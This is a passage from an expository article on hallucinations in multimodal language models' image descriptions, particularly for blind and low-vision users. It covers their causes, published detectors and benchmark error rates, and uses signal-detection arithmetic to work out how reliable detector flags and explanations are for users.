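# Detecting and Explaining Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models: What Helps Human Users

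## Hallucinated image descriptions and the judgement a user has to make

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), also called a vision-language model, takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use MLLMs to caption photographs and to ask what a chart or a letter contains. Blind and low-vision (BLV) users also use them to learn what is in front of a phone's camera. The answers are fluent, but some contain hallucinations, which are claims that the image contradicts or does not support.

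Anyone who reads such an answer has to decide which parts to believe. A detector, a program that judges whether a claim is hallucinated, can help by flagging doubtful claims. An explanation can accompany the claim or the flag and give the user a reason to believe or doubt the claim. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help. Some think they expose errors, because a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad claim. Others think they do harm, because a fluent reason makes a false claim more convincing. Some researchers would check every explanation before a user sees it, while others would replace explanations with signs of reliability, such as whether several answers agree. Much of the disagreement is about whether the explanation itself accurately describes the image and whether the user can check it against the image.

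### From image to text

Most open MLLMs have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents what the patch looks like. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the Qwen2.5-VL models as placing the patch vectors in the language model's context in the same way as word vectors.

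Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

MLLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image, σ is the user's text, ψ is the image encoder, and φ turns the text into vectors. CONN is the connector, FLAT joins the two sets of vectors end to end, and LM is the language model, which gives a probability for each possible next token. Connectors differ widely in how many vectors they output. In LLaVA, an open model that researchers use heavily, the connector takes in 576 patch vectors and outputs 576. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one, which reduces 576 to 144, and Idefics2 reduces the same number to 64. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that keeps the three parts and the merging. Some models are designed differently. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by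 Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that Fuyu-8B, for instance, has no separate pre-trained encoder, and that the training details of closed end-to-end systems are unknown.

Developers usually train the model in two stages, first on image–caption pairs from the web, typically adjusting only the connector, and then on instructions and answers about images. In both stages, the model learns to produce text that is probable given everything before it. Ordinary generation has no step that compares the finished sentence with the picture. The model produces false claims by the same process as true ones, and they read just as smoothly.

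### Why a model states what is not there

A language prior is an expectation that comes from text alone, such as that streets have cars or tables have chairs. The problem comes partly from training data. Bai and colleagues note that instruction examples rarely include questions whose right answer is "no", and that models trained on them lean towards "yes". *PostAlign* (2025) tracked the probability of a correct word, "vase", through the layers of an MLLM. The probability dropped sharply after the 25th layer and ended below that of words for things that were not in the image. The paper also tested whether hallucinated words still appeared when the image was removed, and concluded that priors often override the visual evidence. In extreme cases, a model can describe an image when none was supplied.

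In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each word in a model's answer depends on the image. They ran each model twice, once normally and once with the image features set to zero, and took the difference in each word's log-probability. A difference near zero means that the image hardly affected that word's probability. In LLaVA, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half of an answer to 0.07 in the second, and in another model, Shikra, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. This is decent evidence that these models rely less on the image as an answer goes on. The score is a much weaker guide to which words are false. On 50 photographs, it separated hallucinated from correct object words with an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

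Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, came to a similar conclusion by a different method, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input tokens. They found that hallucinations often arose when the model relied less on the image. However, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Looking Is Not Enough* that a model may give the image plenty of attention and still move towards a wrong answer.

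Visual detail can also be lost before it reaches the language model. Li and colleagues give an example from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by BLV people, with their questions about them. Asked "What is the fifth number?", LLaVA answered "18" when the number was 8. To see what the connector had lost, they trained a second network to rebuild the original patch vectors from the connector's output. Patches covering the 8 were among the ten it rebuilt worst. Across the VizWiz questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell as the reconstruction error in the relevant patches rose. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link between the two, and a bad reconstruction may come from the second network rather than the connector.

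Lost detail probably explains fewer errors than one would guess. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "green" when shown a plainly red traffic light. Either the colour information never reached the language model, or it did and the model failed to use it. To tell these apart, they measured how highly the image vectors at each layer of the language model ranked the right word against its rivals, such as "red" against "green" and "yellow". They then used a simple classifier to estimate from these rankings whether evidence for the right answer was present. On questions about colour, material and shape, it was present in an estimated 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

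The classifier makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, based on how it behaves when the relevant object becomes easier or harder to see. Pushing the model's attention towards the object corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had found evidence as when it had not. The split may well differ for tasks such as reading small print or counting a crowd. But a user can still get a wrong answer about an obvious object in a clear photograph.

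People commonly blame length for errors late in an answer, and *ReactBench* (2026) lists the gradual dilution of visual attention among the known causes of hallucination. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested whether length itself is to blame. They had three older models describe 500 everyday photographs and recorded how far through the answer each object appeared. False objects appeared disproportionately late. In one test, the researchers then cropped each photograph to a central square about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier.

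They suggest that the model runs short of things it has recognised while the context still calls for a full and coherent description, so it adds things that usually go with such a scene. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Errors came earlier when the prompt contained more description. And when they gave the models five different prompts for each image, on average only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared under just one prompt, while the rest appeared under at least two. Getting the same answer twice is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than a user might think.

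Nearly all these experiments used open models with seven or eight billion parameters, several of them released in 2023. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters. The mechanisms may carry over to the systems people use in 2026, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

### Kinds of error

A claim is the smallest statement in a description that can be true or false by itself. "Two dogs lie to the left of a red chair" contains at least six: there are dogs, there are two, they are lying down, there is a chair, it is red, and the dogs are on its left. Any one can be false while the rest are true, which is partly why errors are hard to notice.

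- **Invented object.** In an example from Bai and colleagues, the model adds "some benches and a fence" to a scene that has neither.
- **Wrong attribute.** *Decoding by Perturbation* (2026) shows a model that answers "red" to a question about a pair of glasses. The red thing in the picture is a hoodie.
- **Wrong relation.** Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, show a description that places one object to the right of another when it is on the left.
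- **Wrong count.** A caption mentions three dogs and the photograph has two. Chen and colleagues class this as an error about objects, Bai and colleagues as one about attributes.
- **Misread text.** LLaVA's "18" for an 8 belongs here.
- **Important omission.** A description of a medicine bottle gives the brand and leaves out the expiry date.

*COPO* (2025) treats omission as a form of hallucination, alongside fabrication, but an omission contains no false claim for a detector to flag or a user to reject. Research has mostly neglected omission. Bai and colleagues explain that human judges in a video-description contest cared more about correctness than specificity, and that people are slow to notice when something is missing. A BLV user may have no way to tell that a description has left something out.

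Users also need knowledge beyond what the image shows to recognise some errors. Chen and colleagues describe a model that identified the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. Their definition of hallucination includes conflicts with established knowledge as well as conflicts with the image, so it is broader than the one used here.

### What an explanation can answer

If a model claims that the red traffic light is green, a user might want to know why. An answer has to trace the model's behaviour, as Allouche and Keshet do when they estimate how much each input contributed to a word. The answer should be faithful, meaning that it reports what the model actually relied on. (Surveys use "faithfulness" in a different sense when they call outputs that conflict with the input "faithfulness hallucinations".) An explanation can describe the picture correctly without being faithful, and a faithful one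 can reveal that the model had a poor basis for its claim.

If a detector has flagged the claim, the user may instead want to know why. *HalluScope* (2026) argues that most existing methods give no unified diagnosis and proposes one that combines the error's location, its type and a causal explanation. The detector in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) produces roughly this kind of output. For each problem, it gives the type (object, attribute or relationship), the words at fault, a severity score and a short visual reason. A model then rewrites the description, using a prompt which warns that the tags may be wrong and that the image takes precedence, and a person who sees the same report needs that warning just as much.

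A user may also ask what in the image bears on the claim. "The top lamp is lit" answers this, as does a box around the lamp, and neither requires a theory of what happened inside the model. This is usually the answer that matters to someone deciding whether to cross the road, although it doesn't help if it is false.

Explanations come in two main forms. A rationale is a written explanation in which a model gives reasons for an answer or a flag. Visual evidence points to part of the image with a box, an outline or a heatmap. It depends on grounding, the linking of words in the output to the region they describe. Either form can serve any of the purposes above, and designers do not always make clear which purpose they have in mind. In the example of the glasses and the hoodie, a heatmap of the model's attention would highlight the hoodie, so a user could see where "red" came from. A box around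 the glasses would show their actual colour but not the cause of the mistake. Both would expose the error to a user who can see. A heatmap that highlights the right object proves little, because a model can attend to the right part of the image and still give a wrong answer. A box is no use to someone who cannot see the picture, but a screen reader can read a rationale aloud.

### Discrimination and response bias

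A user who accepts a false claim is over-relying on the model, and one who rejects a true claim is under-relying on it. It is easy to reduce one error by increasing the other. For example, making users suspicious of everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. An explanation should improve discrimination, which is the user's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is separate from response bias, the user's general readiness to accept claims.

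Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a user can tell true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims. It assumes that every claim gives the user some impression of plausibility. True claims seem more plausible on average, but the impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves, one for true claims and one for false. The user accepts any claim whose plausibility is above some threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the user cannot tell true claims from false ones. Moving the threshold does not change d′.

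Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the shares of claims a person accepts are enough to estimate the distance:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the point that has that share of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28, z(0.7) about 0.52 and z(0.3) about −0.52. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the same formula to people who accept or reject advice from an AI system, and measure response bias as

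c = −½ [ z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted) ]

A negative c means a readiness to accept, a positive one a readiness to reject.

In an invented example, a user reads 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, first without help, then with a general warning that the model makes mistakes, and finally with a useful explanation.

| Condition | True claims accepted (of 80) | False claims accepted (of 20) | Judgements right (of 100) | d′ | c |
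|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 72 | 14 | 78 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| General warning | 56 | 8 | 68 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Useful explanation | 72 | 6 | 86 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The warning lowers the user's threshold for rejecting a claim but hardly changes their ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′). They catch 12 errors instead of 6 but also reject 24 true claims instead of 8, so the number of correct judgements falls by ten. With the useful explanation, the user catches 14 of the 20 errors and still rejects only 8 true claims, and d′ more than doubles.

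Total accuracy is also a poor guide, because a user who accepted all 100 claims without reading them would be right 80 times, more often than the careful unaided reader. The warning may still be worth using. It prevents six false acceptances but causes sixteen wrongful rejections, so it is worthwhile if believing a false claim does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as doubting a true one. That is surely the case for a medicine label, but not for a holiday photo. However, a study that reports only how many false claims people caught can't distinguish the warning from the explanation, and one that reports only accuracy can miss a decline in users' ability to discriminate true claims from false ones.

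The formula for d′ breaks down when someone accepts all or none of the claims of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This correction is slightly misleading when the numbers of true and false claims differ. In the example, the user who accepts all 100 claims gets a d′ of about 0.5, despite not distinguishing true claims from false ones at all. Twenty false claims are also very few for judging one person, so experiments need many people or many claims.

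Measured values of d′ can be low. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, which covered skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and online reviews, among other subjects. Most of the datasets used older, specialised AI systems, and none tested MLLM image descriptions. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and in roughly 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a positive c, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to change their answers. Four of the datasets included conditions with explanations, sixteen in all, and these showed no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

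Their rates count only cases of initial disagreement, whereas the table above counts every claim, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The difference matters especially for image descriptions, because a BLV user who asks what a label says often has no prior answer that could conflict with the description, while a dermatologist already has an opinion about the lesion before receiving advice.

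## How false claims are detected, and how often the flags are right

A detector checks the finished text against the picture, a step that ordinary generation leaves out. Most detectors are MLLMs or read the internal states of one, so they are prone to the same mistakes as the models they check. Some judge a whole answer, and others judge single words. Detectors also differ in what information they provide besides the verdict, and an honest explanation of a flag can use only that information.

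### Checking one claim at a time

The obvious way to detect false claims is to split a description into separate claims and check each one. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes how UniHD, a detector from 2024, does this. UniHD first extracts the claims that can be verified, then tests each one with suitable tools. For "two dogs lie to the left of a red chair", an object detector could look for dogs and a chair and return a box around each one it finds. For a claim about a shop sign, UniHD would use a program that reads text in images. A GPT or Gemini model runs the process and gives a verdict on each claim.

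FaithScore (2023) is a simpler method. A language model splits the description into small units, and a second model answers a yes-or-no question about each. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that yes-or-no answers are prone to bias and give no reason for the verdict, and that mistakes in splitting the text carry over into later steps.

UniHD produces more evidence that a designer could show users. It gives a rationale for each verdict, and the designer could also display the bounding boxes or text that its tools returned. However, Wada and colleagues say these tools often make errors. If the object detector misses a small dog in the shadows, UniHD may flag a true claim that the dog is there, and the detector's failure to find it may seem like solid evidence. Developers can also check an explanation claim by claim, as the Visual Fidelity score does.

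The GPT version of UniHD caught 85.3% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the true ones in the image-description part of MHaluBench, a test set used to evaluate several detectors.

### Marking the wrong words

When a detector flags a whole sentence, the user still has to find the error in it. Wada and colleagues built ZINA to mark the exact words that are wrong, name the type of error and propose a correction. Their opening example is a description in which the open doors of a delivery truck reveal "several books". The correct output marks only "books", labels it an object error and suggests "containers and boxes".

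ZINA has six categories of error: object, attribute, number, text, relation and fact. Fact errors are wrong names, such as Steve Jobs for Steve Wozniak. A detector needs knowledge from outside the picture to recognise them.

Earlier systems had a model copy the whole text and insert tags as it went, and one misplaced tag could corrupt the rest of the output. In ZINA, one MLLM lists the suspect words with their error types, and an ordinary program inserts the tags into the original text. A second MLLM then decides whether each tag belongs there and writes the replacement for the tagged passage. Both MLLMs are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B trained for these tasks.

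The detection data came from 211 annotators, who marked errors in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models. For the editing data, a language model inserted errors into descriptions that annotators had judged correct, which produced another 20,000 examples. The inserted errors could depend on each other, since a model that describes nonexistent apples will often also describe where they are.

ZINA scored 45.2 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors flagged. GPT-4o scored 29.4. The researchers say ZINA still flags too few errors, perhaps because the second model is overcautious.

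However, every system in this test also received a long description of the image written by a person. Wada and colleagues reasonably included it to make the evaluation reliable, but someone photographing a letter would not have one. GPT-4o scored 27.0 with the description alone, so adding the image raised its score by barely two points. The test largely involves comparing two texts, and ZINA would probably do worse in an app that had only the photograph.

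A proposed correction is the most useful output a detector can give if it is right, but it is also a new claim about the image and can itself be wrong. When asked to correct a description of a bookshop, GPT-4o replaced the lights above the windows with small books, producing a sentence in which the books illuminate the display.

### Finding the described thing in the picture

Guo and colleagues built VBackChecker on the idea that if a description is true, the thing it describes should be found in the image. The model checks one description at a time and begins its output with one of two markers. The first means that it has found the thing described, and a separate network then outlines it. The second means that it rejects the description, and the model then explains in writing where the text and the image conflict.

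VBackChecker gives visual evidence for descriptions it accepts and a rationale for those it flags. A sighted user would benefit more from visual evidence for the flagged descriptions, since an outline around the chair would be the quickest way to see that it isn't red. VBackChecker learned to write rationales from examples made by another MLLM, which altered true descriptions and explained each change. Since that MLLM had introduced the errors itself, it could explain them without having to detect them.

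Guo and colleagues tested VBackChecker on 3,000 descriptions of objects by 18 MLLMs, most of them from 2024. Three people judged each description, and the majority decided whether it counted as true. VBackChecker rejected 64.1% of the false descriptions and accepted 60.9% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 62.5%. On descriptions by GPT-4o, its accuracy was 54.1%, not much better than chance. But it reached up to 99.3% accuracy on simple questions about whether an object is present, so results on such questions are a poor guide to how a detector will handle real descriptions.

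The same test included GPT-4o as a detector, once giving only a verdict and once explaining its decision. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.3%. GPT-4o caught 53.8% of false descriptions instead of 31.4%, but it accepted only 81.6% of the true ones, down from 93.9%. The d′ calculated from these rates is 1.06 without the explanation and 1.00 with it, so explaining made GPT-4o more likely to call a description false but no better at telling true descriptions from false ones. VBackChecker's d′ on the same descriptions is 0.64.

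### Reading the risk from inside the model

The remaining detectors look for signs of hallucination in the model's internal states instead of comparing its text with the image. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) does this before the model starts writing its answer. It passes the image and the question through the model once, takes one internal vector, and feeds it to a small neural network trained to predict whether the answer will contain a hallucination.

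The tested vectors came from three places: the image encoder, the last image position in the language model, and the last token of the question. The last question token's vector worked best for seven of the eight open models; by that token, the model has processed both the image and the question. Taken from the final layer, this vector gave an average AUROC of 0.87 across the eight models and 0.93 for Gemma-3-12B. AUROC is the chance that a detector will rate a randomly chosen hallucination as riskier than a randomly chosen correct case. The small network runs in 10 to 15 milliseconds, so an application could decline a risky question or send it to a stronger model before the user notices a delay.

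The 0.93 may overstate how well the network detects hallucinations. About two-thirds of the 10,000 questions had yes-or-no answers, which are very different from free descriptions. GPT-4 judged which answers were hallucinated, though it agreed with human judges on 97% of a sample of 200. The training and test questions also came from the same six collections, so the network may have partly learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. It scored lower on relations between objects, at 0.71. The models got 47% of the questions about time and video wrong, and on these the network scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

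HALP produces a single score before the answer is written, so it cannot identify which claims are doubtful. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores each object word separately, using the vectors for the user's instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail." Because the instruction comes after the image in the input, these vectors absorb some information about the image. The method converts each vector into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, a technique known as the logit lens. Real objects tend to get a higher probability than invented ones. In one skiing photograph, the vectors for the image patches gave some support to a bag that wasn't there, while the instruction vectors gave it little.

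The score for an object word o has two parts:

L(o) = (highest probability of o at any instruction position) × (average similarity between o and its best-matching image patches)

C(o) = (2 − ‖h − z‖ / ‖h‖) × (average probability of o at its four best instruction positions)

Score(o) = 0.4 L(o) + 0.6 C(o)

h is the model's vector for the word as it appears in the answer, and z is the average of the vectors at those four instruction positions. L is higher when some part of the image resembles the object, but lower if the instruction vectors don't support that resemblance. C is higher when the word fits what the instruction vectors contain about the whole scene. A word with a low total counts as a hallucination.

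The method needs no training and took about half a second on Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model took almost twenty seconds to write its answer. AUROC on everyday photographs was 0.81 for that model and 0.87 for the older LLaVA-1.5. Lai and colleagues also report an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.967 for Qwen3-VL, but random scores would get about 0.89 because about 89% of the object words were correct.

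Neither method produces written diagnoses like HalluScope's. A designer could show the score as a shade of colour behind the word, or draw the best-matching patches as a heatmap. But another model, not involved in the detection, would have to explain why the word is doubtful. These methods also require access to the model's internals, so an outside developer cannot apply them to a closed model. Comparing several answers to the same question does not require that access.

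### How often current models are wrong

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest figures on how often models hallucinate when describing images and how well detectors identify these errors. The researchers had ten MLLMs describe images from two large collections. Annotators judged each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to tell, and the researchers excluded the last group from the analysis. When they rechecked 539 of the labels, 97% were right. They then used 21 models as detectors to score each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image.

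| Model that wrote the description | Released | False sentences | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT captioner | November 2023 | 26.6% | 0.85 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | January 2024 | 19.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.2% | 0.81 |
| CogVLM 19B | June 2024 | 8.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama-4 Scout | April 2025 | 14.8% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.5% | 0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | November 2025 | 7.6% | 0.62 |

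(Saito and colleagues give 6.5% for Gemini-3-Pro in one place, but their breakdown by model has 7.6%.)

The 6.5% rate is per sentence. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so if errors fell independently, roughly one description in four would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true share somewhat smaller. The images were mostly fairly easy. All the models made more errors on illustrations and on images with text, and BLV users often want to know about text.

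Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro and may have lower rates. How much lower is hard to say, because results depend heavily on what researchers count, and percentages based on different counts are not interchangeable. Lai and colleagues counted object words and found that 10.7% of those from Qwen3-VL-8B were hallucinated, against 22.3% from LLaVA-1.5. Kogilathota and colleagues counted answers to mostly yes-or-no questions and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on under 10% of every type, including fewer than 1% of those about relations.

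The right-hand column is more worrying for anyone designing flags, because better models make fewer errors but those errors are harder to detect. Saito and colleagues explain that strong models understand most scenes, so their remaining errors are subtle. CogVLM is an exception, as its errors are few but easy to detect. The figures for the two newest models are uncertain because they rest on only about 145 and 190 false sentences. Still, none of the 21 detectors scored above 0.62 on Gemini-3-Pro's descriptions.

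### Which errors get through

Detectors in Saito and colleagues' test were worst at catching errors in number and direction, such as a description that says a person facing left is facing right. Users can check a small count in seconds if they can see the picture and have a reason to look, so these would be good errors to flag.

Detectors also favoured sentences from the beginning of a description, whether true or false, even though they saw each sentence alone and without its position. The likely cause is that opening sentences are generic summaries of the scene, which are very common in MLLMs' training data. First sentences did contain the fewest errors. Error rates were highest in the second to fourth sentences, which give the details, and fell again after the sixth, where models often turn to closing remarks. By contrast, in the older models that Zheng and colleagues studied, invented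 objects were concentrated late in the answer. The two results are compatible because Saito and colleagues counted every kind of error and used mostly newer models, but a rule such as "distrust the end" looks unsafe.

A further test paired sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each sentence. The hallucinated sentences received higher probabilities. A detector with the same language prior as the model that wrote the sentences will therefore tend to rate that model's errors as plausible.

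Models are worst at detecting false claims in their own descriptions. Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector overall and scored above 0.80 on most other models' descriptions, but it scored only 0.54 on its own. GPT-4o scored 0.58 on its own. Part of the difficulty is that strong models' errors are harder to detect, since other detectors also struggled with Gemini-3-Pro's descriptions. But when Saito and colleagues adjusted for how good each detector was on average, models still did markedly worse on their own output. Users therefore gain little when an assistant double-checks its own description. Averaging the scores of two different detectors usually improved results by two to four points out of 100, though the gain was smaller on Gemini-3-Pro's descriptions.

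Detecting that a sentence contains an error is also easier than locating the wrong words in it. Saito and colleagues told four models that sentences contained an error and asked which words were wrong. The best model, the larger Llama-4, located 24.2% of the wrong passages on average. The ranking also differed from the one for detecting sentences with errors, with GPT-4o mini ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Even when a sentence does contain an error, an underline that looks precise may therefore mark words that are correct.

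A public competition produced better, though still modest, results on marking words. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how 27 teams, working in Chinese, English, French and Italian, built systems to estimate the probability that each character of an answer belongs to a hallucination and to name the type of error. One measure divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked, so 1 is a perfect match. The best systems averaged 0.51 on this measure across the languages. The highest correlation between a system's probabilities and the annotators' was 0.58, and it was 0.46 when the system also had to get the type of error right.

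The final ranking is weak evidence of which system is best, because the leading English system placed anywhere from first to tenth when the organisers repeatedly resampled the test items. Several entries used only the text, not the image. Such a detector can learn which phrases tend to be wrong, but it cannot offer visual evidence for any flag.

The systems also left more answers unmarked than people did. Annotators marked nothing in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, while the systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0%. Vázquez and colleagues point out that their measures do not directly assess whether a system was right to leave an answer unmarked.

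### Where people disagree about what is false

All these figures treat human judgement as the right answer, and the competition's data can be used to check how reliable that judgement is. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 answers about images, of which 18,400 came from five open MLLMs and 1,600 were written by people with deliberate mistakes. Three annotators marked almost every answer, using five error types: invention, mischaracterisation (the thing is present but wrongly described), misread text, miscounting and other.

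Annotators agreed most on the errors that people had written and least on a random sample of model output. People who plant an error tend to make it a clear one, and most of their answers got exactly one mark. Model errors are less clear-cut. One French answer says that a black sheep is grazing, with its head down, in the green grass around it. All three annotators marked it as an invention, but one marked the entire answer and the other two marked different parts of it. If the sheep isn't there, it isn't obvious whether "green grass" is false too, and a detector that marks only "black sheep" would mark less than any of the three annotators did.

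Under the instructions, annotators also had to mark facts that could not be verified from the image, even true ones. A correct statement about when a building was built would therefore be marked, although believing it would do the user no harm. Annotators had to leave phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked, because the researchers consider it good for a model to express uncertainty. But a user might well want a flag on a hedged guess about a medicine label.

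So no detector can agree perfectly with annotators, and an overlap of 0.51 is somewhat less bad than it looks. For users, disagreement about where an error starts and ends matters less than disagreement about whether there is one, since a flag that covers a few extra words still draws attention to the right place. SHEEP's questions come from collections that researchers built to provoke errors, with false premises and oddities such as three-legged cats, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes about everyday photographs.

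### What a flag is worth

A user who sees a flag wants to know how likely the claim is to be false. None of the measures so far gives this probability, because it also depends on what share of all claims are false.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A detector catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It therefore flags 70 false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones, so 70 of its 160 flags (44%) are right. Of the 840 claims it doesn't flag, 30 (3.6%) are false.

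In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, h the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

When 10% of claims are false (p = 10%), true claims outnumber false ones nine to one, so most flags are right only if the share of false claims flagged (h) is more than nine times the share of true claims flagged (f). A detector that catches 70% of false claims would therefore have to flag fewer than 7.8% of true ones.

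The invented detector is good by current standards. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, its rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90, while the highest value that Saito and colleagues recorded for any pairing of detector and describing model was 0.87. The table applies the published rates of real detectors to the same 1,000 claims. This assumes that the rates would carry over, which favors the detectors because they are less accurate on newer models. The rates for GPT-4o and VBackChecker are for whole descriptions of objects, each containing several claims.

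| Detector | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
| UniHD, GPT version | 85.3% | 22.3% | 30% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 6.1% | 36% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 53.8% | 18.4% | 25% | 5.9% |
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 39.1% | 15% | 6.1% |

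On its own test set, 82.5% of UniHD's flags were right. UniHD's published rates imply that about 55% of the claims in that set were false, a far higher share than any current model produces when it describes an ordinary photograph. The drop to 30% comes entirely from this difference in the share of false claims. Any report of how often flags are right should therefore include that share.

VBackChecker writes a rationale for each rejection, so in this example it would write about 416 rationales. About 352 of those would explain an error that does not exist.

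If the describing model improves and the detector stays the same, a smaller share of the flags will be right. With 25% of claims false, 70% of the invented detector's flags would be right. With 6.5% false, GPT-5's rate per sentence, the figure falls to 33%. Unflagged claims become more reliable, with only 2.3% false. In practice, though, the detector also performs worse, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Gemini-3-Pro had an AUROC of 0.76 as the detector for GPT-5's descriptions. If it were set to flag 10% of true sentences, it would catch about 38% of the false ones on the bell-curve model. About one flag in five would be right, and 4.5% of the unflagged sentences would still be false, compared with 6.5% of all sentences without any checking.

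A flag that reads "incorrect" or "hallucination" would therefore usually be wrong. "May be wrong: check the colour of the chair" is closer to what the detector can support, and it shows the user what to check. If the detector is good at finding the sentences that contain errors but poor at finding the exact words, it is better to flag the whole sentence and tell the user that the error could be anywhere in it. A developer can also raise the threshold, which makes flags rarer and more often right but means that more errors are missed.

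Assuming that unflagged claims are true is the more dangerous mistake, because nothing on the screen prompts the user to question them. In a description with 20 claims, the invented detector would raise about three flags and, if errors are independent, would miss at least one error 46% of the time. Even when Saito and colleagues kept only the fifth of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, 5.0% were false, down from 8.2%. A green tick or the word "verified" on unflagged text would overstate its reliability. It would also suggest that the description is complete, although none of these detectors checks for omissions, such as the expiry date that the model left out.

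## The case that explanations help users catch errors

If more than half of a detector's flags are wrong, a user who accepts them all will reject more true claims than false ones. The user therefore has to check each flag against the picture, and an explanation can make that quicker. For example, if a detector only flags "the chair is red" in a description of a crowded dining room, the user has to search the photograph for the chair. If it adds that "the chair nearest the window is brown," the user knows where to look and can check the explanation without having to trust it.

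The strongest version of the argument is that a good explanation makes a claim so easy to check that the effort is worth it, given the harm that trusting a wrong claim could do. The explanation doesn't need to be correct, as long as the user can quickly see whether it is. It also lets the user dismiss a false alarm as quickly as they can confirm a real error.

### When checking is worth the effort

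Earlier experiments had often found that people accept an AI system's wrong answers just as readily when explanations come with them. One reading is that over-reliance is a fixed weakness of human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with the task against those of just accepting the answer. In a simplified form, a user should check a claim when

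probability that the claim is false × harm of believing it > effort of checking it

Suppose that believing a false claim about a café menu wastes a minute. With the invented detector from the previous section, a flagged claim has a 44% chance of being false, so it is worth spending up to 26 seconds to check it. An unflagged claim has a 3.6% chance, which justifies only about two seconds. If finding the dish on a crowded menu takes 40 seconds, the user should skip the check even when the claim is flagged. A box around the right line might cut the search to three seconds, making the check clearly worthwhile. In terms of the inequality, a flag raises the expected time saved by checking (the left side), while an explanation such as the box reduces the time needed to check (the right side). But reading an explanation also takes time, perhaps fifteen seconds for a sixty-word rationale, before the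 user has even looked at the menu.

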